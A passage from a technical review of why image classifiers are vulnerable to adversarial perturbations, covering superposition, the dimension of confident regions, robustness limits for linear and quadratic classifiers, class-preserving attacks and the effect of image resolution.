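If networks respond to fine patterns because those patterns help separate the classes, their vulnerability may come from what they have learned. Two recent accounts develop this idea, and in both, linear summation explains at most how an attack works. According to the superposition account, a network represents so many features that they overlap, and an attacker exploits the overlaps. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network confidently assigns so much of image space to each class that every image is close to regions assigned to other classes.

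### Features that share dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains fur", that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means representing more than m features, so some of their directions are not at right angles. Measuring one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Interference usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one input.

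Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features by directions 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer's output is x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. Its dot product with v₁ is the reading for feature 1:

reading = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

Feature 1 counts as present when x₁ is above 0.5, and the network applies the same threshold to its reading. On the input (1, 0, 0), the reading is 1, which is correct. An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.3 can turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). Feature 1 is still present, but its reading drops to 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.4, so the network treats it as absent. With a third unit, each feature could have its own dimension, so the reading would be 0.7 and the attack would fail.

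This example is entirely linear. As in the 2014 argument, the attacker's gain is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5). Superposition adds to that argument a reason for the network's weights of −0.5 on features that are irrelevant to feature 1. The sum grows as more features share the plane, from 2 for three evenly spaced directions to 3.2 for five.

Overlap doesn't always help an attacker, though. If the network had to name the strongest of the three features and did so by picking the largest reading, no attack could make it answer wrongly. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the sum of all three strengths, so the largest reading always belongs to the strongest feature.

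In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass many features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. When each feature appeared on fewer inputs, the networks packed more features into each dimension and became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. More data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much adversarial vulnerability superposition causes in practice.

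### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them with ReLUs. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature appeared from 100% to 10% of inputs. To estimate the number of features per dimension, they divided the sum of the squared weights by 20, since each represented feature has a direction of length about 1. The correlation between this estimate and vulnerability was about 0.99 when they calculated the attacks directly from the overlaps between feature directions. Gradient attacks showed the same trend, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

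Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to fool than their level of superposition predicted, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network to look for the mechanism. The inputs had 30 features with large values and 70 with small ones. The small ones stood in for non-robust features, which predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed in 2019 that such features were a cause of adversarial examples in their own right. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 small features and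 kept the 30 large ones. The design made this result likely, because the large features were 30 times as large as the small ones and the attack budget was a tenth of the length of the whole input, more than enough to swamp a small feature. Elimadi had also chosen the four levels because adversarial training dropped more features there than ordinary training did.

Evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's outputs as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition.

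Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each feature's share p of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

The feature count F is 4 when four features have equal shares and close to 1 when one feature has nearly everything. Under adversarial training, F rose by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, since robustness can improve while superposition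 increases. That conclusion depends on how well F measures superposition. F is sensitive to how the autoencoder was trained, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more overlaps that an attacker can use.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find that controlled examples link overlapping directions to adversarial vulnerability. They consider it unresolved whether this mechanism is necessary, or even common, in deep networks generally.

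### A linear network with and without overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoided the measurement problem by using a classifier whose overlaps the researchers could control. Each input contains several numbers for each of k classes. The network linearly compresses the input into m dimensions, then applies a second linear step to compute a score for each class. The correct label is defined as the class whose numbers have the largest sum, so the researchers could check that a perturbation changed the prediction but not the true class.

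Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_a and w_b be the directions that determine the scores of classes a and b. For a given Euclidean length, the perturbation that most favours a over b is parallel to

Eᵀ(w_a − w_b)

If the class directions overlap, this perturbation also changes inputs that belong to other classes. PGD found almost exactly the perturbations given by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

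The match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear function and would hold for any linear classifier. In a more informative control experiment, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This network was just as linear as the vulnerable ones, so linearity alone can't have caused the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the linearity hypothesis, in which linearity lets gradient attacks work and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. At least in this model, the superposition account therefore includes the 2014 argument and explains where the harmful weights come from.

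They then added a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the new label. The average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had 10. Yet Shi and colleagues point out that robustness stayed low at every width. Overlaps in the last layer can explain how an attack on a narrow network affects the other classes, but attacks can succeed without them. Overlaps in earlier layers might still matter, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

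Weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. In transformers without an added narrow layer, raising weight decay twentyfold reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay may therefore increase overlap, even though it can reduce boundary tilting.

### The dimension of a network's confident regions

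Salvatore and colleagues examine a network's inputs instead of its internal features. For each class, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient of the class probability until the probability exceeds 0.9, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.

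They then measure the variance λ of the samples along each principal component and calculate the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one.

| Network | Pixel values | Dimension of confident region | Dimension of natural images of one class |
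|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had similarly large regions, even for a prompt of random letters.

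Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose regions had only 80 to 140 dimensions. Samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the connection with a toy model. The confident region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region is approximately

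(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance from the image to the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions.

For CIFAR-10, the estimated squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even 50 is far more than an attacker can cover, because a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a squared length of only about 3. Under the same formula, a ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468, so high dimension alone doesn't make the distance small. Real networks fit the idea better than the toy model does. Their measured squared distance from noise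 fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions to nearly zero for the highest-dimensional ones, and distances from natural images followed the same trend.

The sampling method probably explains part of this correlation. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their participation ratio is close to 3,072 whatever the region's overall shape. For ordinary networks, the samples had a variance of about 0.1 in nearly every direction, close to the 0.083 of the noise they started from. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

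Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had estimated the dimension differently. They took random flat slices of image space and searched each one for an image the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. The higher the dimension of the region of such images, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to meet it. On CIFAR-10, slices of about 70 dimensions or fewer were enough, so these regions also had more than 3,000 dimensions. But more accurate networks, and those more robust to ordinary image corruption, had higher-dimensional regions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because corruption is a different test from a deliberate attack, but low dimension evidently doesn't go with every kind of robustness.

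A purely linear classifier also has a full-dimensional confident region. In two-class logistic regression, the probability of a class exceeds 0.9 wherever the score exceeds about 2.2, so the confident region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Gradient ascent moves every noise image in the same direction until it crosses that boundary. The samples still vary as much as the original noise in the other 3,071 directions, so their participation ratio is about 3,071, provided that few pixels reach 0 or 1. This holds for almost any weights, so a robust linear classifier can have the same dimension as a fragile one.

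The figure of 3,060 is therefore to be expected if ordinary networks are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly written in 2014 that networks answer correctly only on a thin sheet around the data and make confident mistakes almost everywhere else. The low dimensions of robust networks imply strong nonlinearity over the distance from noise to the confident region, which is about 24 in Euclidean length. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves at most 1.7, and a network could be nearly linear over that distance.

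### Whether iterative attacks refute linearity

Salvatore and colleagues object to the linearity hypothesis because PGD beats FGSM. Their objection is sound when there are only two classes, because one FGSM step is the best attack on a two-class linear model.

With three or more classes, however, PGD can beat FGSM even if every class score is exactly linear. The gradient of the loss combines one direction for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability, and these probabilities change during the attack. Suppose the correct class leads two rivals, A and B, by 5 points each, and the attacker can change each of three coordinates by up to 0.1. Relative to the correct class, A's score changes at rates of (10, 40, −20) and B's at (10, −20, 30). A and B are equally probable at first, so the loss gradient has the same signs as the sum of their rates, (20, 20, 10). FGSM therefore adds 0.1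 to every coordinate. A gains 3 points and B gains 2, so the label stays the same. PGD starts in the same direction, but A soon becomes probable enough relative to B that the gradient for the third coordinate turns negative. PGD ends at (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), where A has gained 7 points and overtaken the correct class.

In deep networks, the gradients of the class scores also change as an attack moves the input, as the failure of FGSM-trained networks under PGD suggests. Gorton and Lewis found a related difference inside a ResNet-18. FGSM barely changed the average number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage, from 126 to 128, while PGD raised it to 351. They suggest that iterative attacks are better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. The dimension of a confident region doesn't similarly explain the difference between the attacks, because it doesn't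 determine how many steps an attacker needs to reach the region.

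## When a linear classifier can be fooled and when it cannot

Linearity alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues' control network was entirely linear and had no adversarial examples, but FGSM fooled the 2014 logistic regression model, which was also linear, on 99% of 3s and 7s.

For a two-class linear classifier there is an exact condition. The sign of the score, w · x + b, determines the class, and the margin at x is the score's absolute value. Since the attacker's largest gain is ε times the dual norm of w, an attack can change the answer at x if and only if

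ε × (dual norm of w) > |w · x + b|

The smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision has size equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a normalized margin. For the max norm, the 2014 formula for the attacker's gain, εmn, is the perturbation size times this dual norm. The formula leaves out the margin, but large weights make a classifier vulnerable only if its margins are small in comparison.

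*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the share of inputs on which an attack can cause an error against the maximum perturbation size. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proves that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve, because it multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant. The choice of norm can still change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose one classifier gives a single pixel a weight of 1, and another gives each of 100 pixels a weight of 0.1. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1, so at a score of 1 both classifiers withstand any perturbation with a Euclidean length below 1. In the max norm, an attack must still change a pixel by 1 to reach the first classifier's decision boundary, but it can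 reach the second's by changing each pixel by only 0.1.

### Half-black and half-white images

Tanay and Griffin's counterexample uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both classes the left half is random noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The right half is black (0) in one class and white (1) in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right.

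Suppose the weights are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, with the boundary halfway between the classes. The score is then −2,500 for a black right half and 2,500 for a white one, and the absolute weights add up to 5,000. The smallest max-norm change that reaches the boundary is 2,500/5,000 = 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes. Doubling the change turns black into white and produces a genuine image of the other class. A budget of 8/255 moves the score by only about 157 of the 2,500 needed to reach the boundary.

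Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, interpret the linearity hypothesis as predicting that all linear classifiers are vulnerable, and they accept the counterexample as a refutation. The counterexample does refute that prediction, since these images have 10,000 dimensions. It also contradicts a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples." But one robust classifier doesn't refute their weaker conclusion that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples.

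A variation on the same problem supports the weaker claim. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise. Any sensible boundary misclassifies half of these noise images, so the lowest achievable error was 2.5%. With regularisation, the support vector machine learned almost the same weights as before. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, by using accidental differences between pixels. A barely perceptible perturbation with no visible meaning could then fool it, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet. Both classifiers were linear and were trained on the same images, so the difference in robustness came from how closely they fitted the noise.

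### Whether the MNIST perturbations count

The usual evidence that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples comes from linear classifiers on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin doubt that these classifiers suffer from the same problem as deep networks, because the perturbations are plainly visible. Their linear support vector machine for 3s and 7s, which had a test error of 2.7%, misclassified 99% of digits only when the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 4.6, about half that of a typical digit. They also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that a person would not readily connect the perturbation with 3s and 7s. To them, the weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the attack erases some of one digit and draws in some of the other. GoogLeNet's perturbation, by contrast, is fine-grained and meaningless to a person.

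An adversarial perturbation can be visible as long as it preserves the image's true class, and people can still read the perturbed digits. The perturbations' resemblance to the class averages is a better objection than their visibility, because adding a faint 7 to a 3 moves the image towards a different true class. Even if these images count as adversarial examples, coarse, visible changes to digits don't explain why faint noise fools a deep network on photographs.

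But other linear classifiers fail under changes that are hard to see. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained a linear support vector machine to separate MNIST 4s from 5s, after shifting the digits slightly at random and scaling each image to length 1. The smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer averaged 0.08 in length, which they describe as hardly perceptible. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. For CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, the corresponding figures were 0.04 and 0.39.

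These classifiers were not very accurate, with test errors of 7.0% and 21.3%, and the ImageNet classifier in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* was far worse. But a linear classifier doesn't have to be inaccurate to be fooled. After pixel normalisation or whitening, Tanay and Griffin's MNIST classifiers had test errors of at most 1.5%, yet their boundaries were tilted almost as far as possible. The objection therefore holds for the classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues used, but not for linear classifiers in general.

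### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

On some tasks, an attacker can fool every accurate linear classifier with a tiny perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with square images that contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A person sees only the direction of the line. A linear classifier has to rely on the slight difference in brightness, because the images in each class average to a uniform grey.

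For a 50 × 50 image with a = 0.002, a linear classifier that sums all the pixels is always right. But changing every pixel by 0.002, about half the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is enough to reach the classifier's decision boundary. This perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1, compared with about 7 for the line. Random noise must be at least 15 times as long as the perturbation to change 1% of the classifier's answers.

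No other accurate linear classifier does better on this task. If a linear classifier makes no errors and the two classes are equally common, the average distance from an image to the boundary is

w · (mean of class 1 − mean of class 2) ÷ (2 × length of w)

This can't exceed half the distance between the two class means, and equals that limit only if the weights are parallel to the line joining the means, so that the deviation angle is zero. For the line images, the limit is 0.1. For the half-black and half-white images, the means differ by 1 on 5,000 pixels, so the limit is 35.4, and the ideal classifier reaches it.

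Errors loosen the limit, because a classifier that is often wrong can be very robust, and one that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. For the 4s and 5s, half the distance between the means was 0.14, and allowing for the 7% error rate raises the limit to at least 0.28. The limit therefore rules out an accurate linear classifier that is very robust on this task, but it doesn't explain why the measured average was only 0.08.

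Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is a classifier that is too inflexible for its task. They compare linear classifiers with quadratic ones, whose score is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels. For 2 × 2 line images, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, this quadratic score separates the classes perfectly:

(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The score is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one. The added brightness cancels out in both differences, so the classifier has to use the direction of the line. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of length 0.71, half the length of the line, whatever the value of a. When a = 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to fool the best linear classifier.

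The general limit for quadratic classifiers depends on how much the classes differ in the average products of pixel pairs, rather than in the average pixels. Two classes can have nearly equal means and still differ greatly in these products. For the MNIST 4s and 5s, the quadratic limit is 1.4, ten times the linear one, but it is too loose to be informative because the images have a length of only 1. The average perturbation needed to fool the quadratic classifier was 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the linear one, and its test error was 1%. On the aeroplanes and cars, the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one but no more robust, failing at an average of 0.03. Ordinary training may therefore not produce a more robust classifier even when the limit is higher.

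### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

The dispute about MNIST was hard to settle partly because nobody can say exactly when a perturbed 3 stops being a 3. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, avoid this difficulty by studying data whose true class depends on a known linear score, w* · x. A trained classifier has its own weights, ŵ, and predicts the class from the sign of ŵ · x. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the true score, which means the perturbation δ must satisfy w* · δ = 0.

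This restriction reduces the attacker's gain. Since w* · δ is zero, subtracting any multiple of w* from ŵ makes no difference to the gain ŵ · δ. The attacker can therefore use only the part of ŵ that remains after one subtracts the multiple of w* that leaves the smallest dual norm. If r denotes these stray weights, a consistent attack exists at x if and only if

ε × (dual norm of r) ≥ |ŵ · x|

The ordinary condition is the same but uses all the weights. In the half-black and half-white example, the true score is the brightness of the right half, and the ideal classifier's weights are proportional to the weights in that score. Its stray weights are therefore all zero, so no consistent attack exists at any budget.

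For Euclidean attacks, r is the component of ŵ perpendicular to w*. The alignment m is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. If ŵ has length 1, r has length √(1 − m²), and the attacker's gain is ε√(1 − m²).

How many inputs are vulnerable depends on the typical margin. Suppose that each of an input's d coordinates is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, so that inputs have a length of about 1. The score ŵ · x is then also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Measured in standard deviations, the attacker's gain is

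t = ε√d × √(1 − m²)

and a consistent attack exists whenever the score lies within t standard deviations of zero. The probability of this is 2Φ(t) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t.

With an alignment of 0.95 and a budget of 0.1 (10% of the input's length), t is 0.1 × 28 × 0.312 = 0.87 for d = 784, and the probability is about 0.62. For d = 150,528, t is about 12, and the probability is practically 1. Here are the results for other alignments with the same budget. The ordinary error rate is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180°.

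| Alignment | Ordinary error | Vulnerable inputs, d = 784 | Vulnerable inputs, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 62% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 31% | nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 3% | 42% |

The probability includes every change of answer, even those that correct a mistake. In the 62% case, the classifier was already wrong on about 10% of inputs, so the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one on about 52%.

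These percentages support the claim that a linear classifier can be accurate and still fail under perturbations that preserve the true class. They don't carry over directly to photographs, because the Gaussian inputs have no gap between the classes, while real photographs of different objects are much further apart. At d = 784, a typical Gaussian input lies only 1/28 of its length from the *true* boundary, so an attacker with a 10% budget could change the true class of more than 99% of inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore use budgets that shrink as d grows when they analyze trained classifiers. Their figures also underestimate how many class-preserving attacks exist, because keeping the true score exactly constant is a stricter requirement than keeping the true class.

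### What makes stray weights dangerous

In the Gaussian model, more training data improves the alignment, but with finite data even the best possible method usually leaves some stray weights. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks an irreducible statistical phenomenon under their assumptions. If most of the true weights are zero, however, enough data may allow a method to recover them exactly.

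Sparse weights also help against attacks with a max-norm budget. Suppose d = 784, the true class depends on one pixel, and the classifier has an alignment of 0.95. If its stray weights are spread evenly over the other 783 pixels, their absolute values add up to 8.7. If all the stray weight is on one pixel, the sum is 0.31. A budget of 0.1/28 per pixel allows a consistent attack on 62% of inputs in the first case and 2.5% in the second. The two classifiers are equally vulnerable to Euclidean attacks.

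In the Gaussian model, high accuracy requires good alignment because inputs vary equally in all directions. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, which makes boundary tilting possible. In the earlier tilting example, a classifier whose boundary was tilted by 90% of a right angle disagreed with the untilted one on only about 0.2% of inputs. If the untilted score is the true one, the tilted classifier's alignment is 0.16. If inputs varied equally in all directions, the same alignment would give an error rate of 45%.

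Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated how vulnerability depends on the position of the stray weights when alignment is fixed at 0.5. They made the true score depend on the direction with the most variance. The more the variance was concentrated in a few directions, the fewer inputs were vulnerable, because the score varied more while the attacker's gain stayed the same. But a classifier was always more vulnerable when its stray weights were in low-variance directions than when they were in high-variance ones.

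Training can't target the stray weights, because the true weights are unknown. It can penalise the dual norm of all the weights, which is never smaller than the dual norm of the stray ones. Shrinking every weight by the same factor wouldn't make the classifier more robust, so the penalty has to be balanced against the need for large margins. If a linear boundary can separate the training images, the most robust classifier on those images has the smallest dual norm among classifiers that give every image a margin of at least 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) credits this result to Ben-Tal and colleagues. For max-norm attacks, this penalty favours sparse classifiers.

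Adversarial training of logistic regression uses the same norm but applies it inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from each image's margin. The penalty therefore fades for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to apply.

The effect of extra parameters is less clear. Vilucchio and colleagues studied a classifier that uses p features computed from d underlying inputs, plus noise, while the attacker changes only the underlying inputs. If p is larger than d, some of the classifier's weights can lie in directions that the attacker's changes never reach. These weights add to the typical score through the noise but do not help the attacker. With optimally tuned robust training, adding features reduced the total error under consistent attacks over the range they plotted,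 but slightly increased the share of inputs that were classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Both trends reverse with extremely many features. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same artificial data behaved similarly.

### Conditions for a successful attack

If the true class depends on a linear score, a perturbation that leaves this score unchanged can fool a linear classifier on many inputs when two conditions hold:

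- The classifier has stray weights, meaning that its weights aren't proportional to those of the true score.
- The budget times the dual norm of the stray weights is at least as large as the margin on many inputs.

Several things make the second condition easier to meet:

- The class means are close together, which limits the average distance from the images to any accurate linear boundary.
- The stray weights are spread over many pixels and the attack has a max-norm budget.
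- The data vary little in some directions, so the boundary can tilt into them at little cost in accuracy.
- The classifier has few training examples per dimension, or too little regularisation to stop it fitting accidental differences between them.

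## Whether higher resolution makes classifiers easier to fool

The 2014 argument is based only on the attacker's gain, εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin reply that the classifier's ordinary output, w · x, also grows in proportion to n if typical weights and pixel values stay the same. For example, if every pixel is replaced with four copies of itself, each with the original weight, a score of 3 becomes 12, and a perturbation that used to change the score by 2 now changes it by 8. The ratio stays the same, so the larger image is no easier to attack.

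Tanay and Griffin tested whether higher resolution makes classifiers easier to fool, using linear support vector machines that separate MNIST 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. The number of inputs rose from 784 to 40,000, but the test error stayed at 2.7%. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31. The root-mean-square change per pixel was similar at both sizes, 0.164 at the smaller and 0.155 at the larger, so the perturbations looked about equally strong.

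Trained networks often behave differently, and comparing the experiments requires a common measure. Making each side of an image b times as long gives it b² times as many pixels. If the attacker still needs the same change per pixel, the Euclidean length of the total change grows by a factor of b. Under the square-root law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the attacker needs only 1/b of the change per pixel, so the Euclidean length stays the same.

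### Images enlarged by copying pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Their convolutional networks had the same number of parameters at every size, with each filter's inputs spaced out to cover a similar part of the picture. Accuracy did not depend on image size. But gradients on test images grew in proportion to √d, roughly eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, and vulnerability rose with them. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this trend, and strong enough training removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at every size, as if the networks first shrank each image back to 32 pixels a side.

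Copying pixels adds no information, so it shouldn't make the task harder. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. The lowest possible failure rate against perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε on the original digits equals the lowest possible rate against perturbations of length up to bε on the enlarged ones. This is because a classifier of the enlarged digits can first average each block, which restores the original digit and shrinks a perturbation of length bε to at most ε.

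When Shafahi and colleagues used ordinary training on enlarged digits, perturbations of the same Euclidean length fooled the resulting networks far more often than the original network, a larger effect than the square-root law predicts. After adversarial training, the perturbation length needed to fool a network doubled each time the side of the image doubled. For these images, the extra vulnerability therefore came from the training method.

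The number of inputs also explains little about differences between datasets. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has about as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image (3,136 versus 3,072), but Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images. Even within one dataset, the trend can reverse. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by interpolation and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew, but that it was also lower for very small images under all but one of the attacks.

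### How both results can hold

Suppose each pixel becomes a block of 8 × 8 identical pixels, as when a CIFAR-10 image grows from 32 to 256 pixels a side. The ordinary score of a linear classifier depends only on the sum of the 64 weights in each block, because the 64 pixels have the same value. An attacker can change each pixel separately, so the gain depends on the sum of their absolute values. If the weights in a block have random signs, they mostly cancel in the ordinary score but not in the attacker's gain:

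| Weights within each block | Ordinary score | Attacker's gain | Change per pixel needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 copies of the original weight | 64 times as large | 64 times as large | Unchanged |
| 64 random weights of the original typical size | about 8 times as large | about 64 times as large | about 1/8 |

Copied weights give Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio, and random weights give the square-root law. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither result, so the comparison holds even though larger layers start with smaller weights.

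Which case applies depends on training. When the pixels in a block are identical in every training image, gradient descent updates all their weights by the same amount, which changes the average weight in the block but preserves any initial differences between the weights. A linear support vector machine retains no initial differences because its solution is a weighted sum of training images. Its weights on enlarged digits are therefore about as smooth as the digits, which explains Tanay and Griffin's result.

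Copying each pixel into an 8 × 8 block leaves 63 of every 64 dimensions unused. A network that starts from random weights can keep the differences between its weights within a block, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues about unused dimensions. Convolutional networks use the same filters at every position, so the differences to compare are in the input gradient rather than in individual weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report the size of those gradients, but not how much they varied within a block.

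Tanay and Griffin's proviso can also fail because the new pixels carry no signal. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) put grey borders of various widths around MNIST digits. A border leaves the distances between images unchanged. In a linear classifier, the weights on the border pixels would add the same constant to every image's score, but an attacker could still exploit them by changing those pixels. They trained a convolutional network at each width and found that the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool it fell as the border widened, then levelled off. Wider borders also made networks easier to fool on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

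They doubt that leftover starting weights are the main cause, because the learned weights grow without limit during training and eventually make the leftovers negligible. In their model, images form clusters, and each cluster has its own fixed offset, partly in directions along which its images don't otherwise vary. A two-layer ReLU network learns weights in those directions, which an attacker can exploit. As the number of such directions grows, the max-norm perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero. In simulations, small starting weights and weight decay, which both shrink the leftovers, helped only slightly. This suggests that sensitivity to extra dimensions can come from training as well as from starting weights, at least when the clusters have offsets of this kind.

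### Photographs at different resolutions

Real high-resolution photographs contain details that enlarged images lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started with large images and shrank them to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

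The researchers trained four kinds of network on each dataset at each resolution: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Each kind had four versions, one with normal training, one with adversarial training, and two with defences that clean up the input (JPEG compression and denoising), for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

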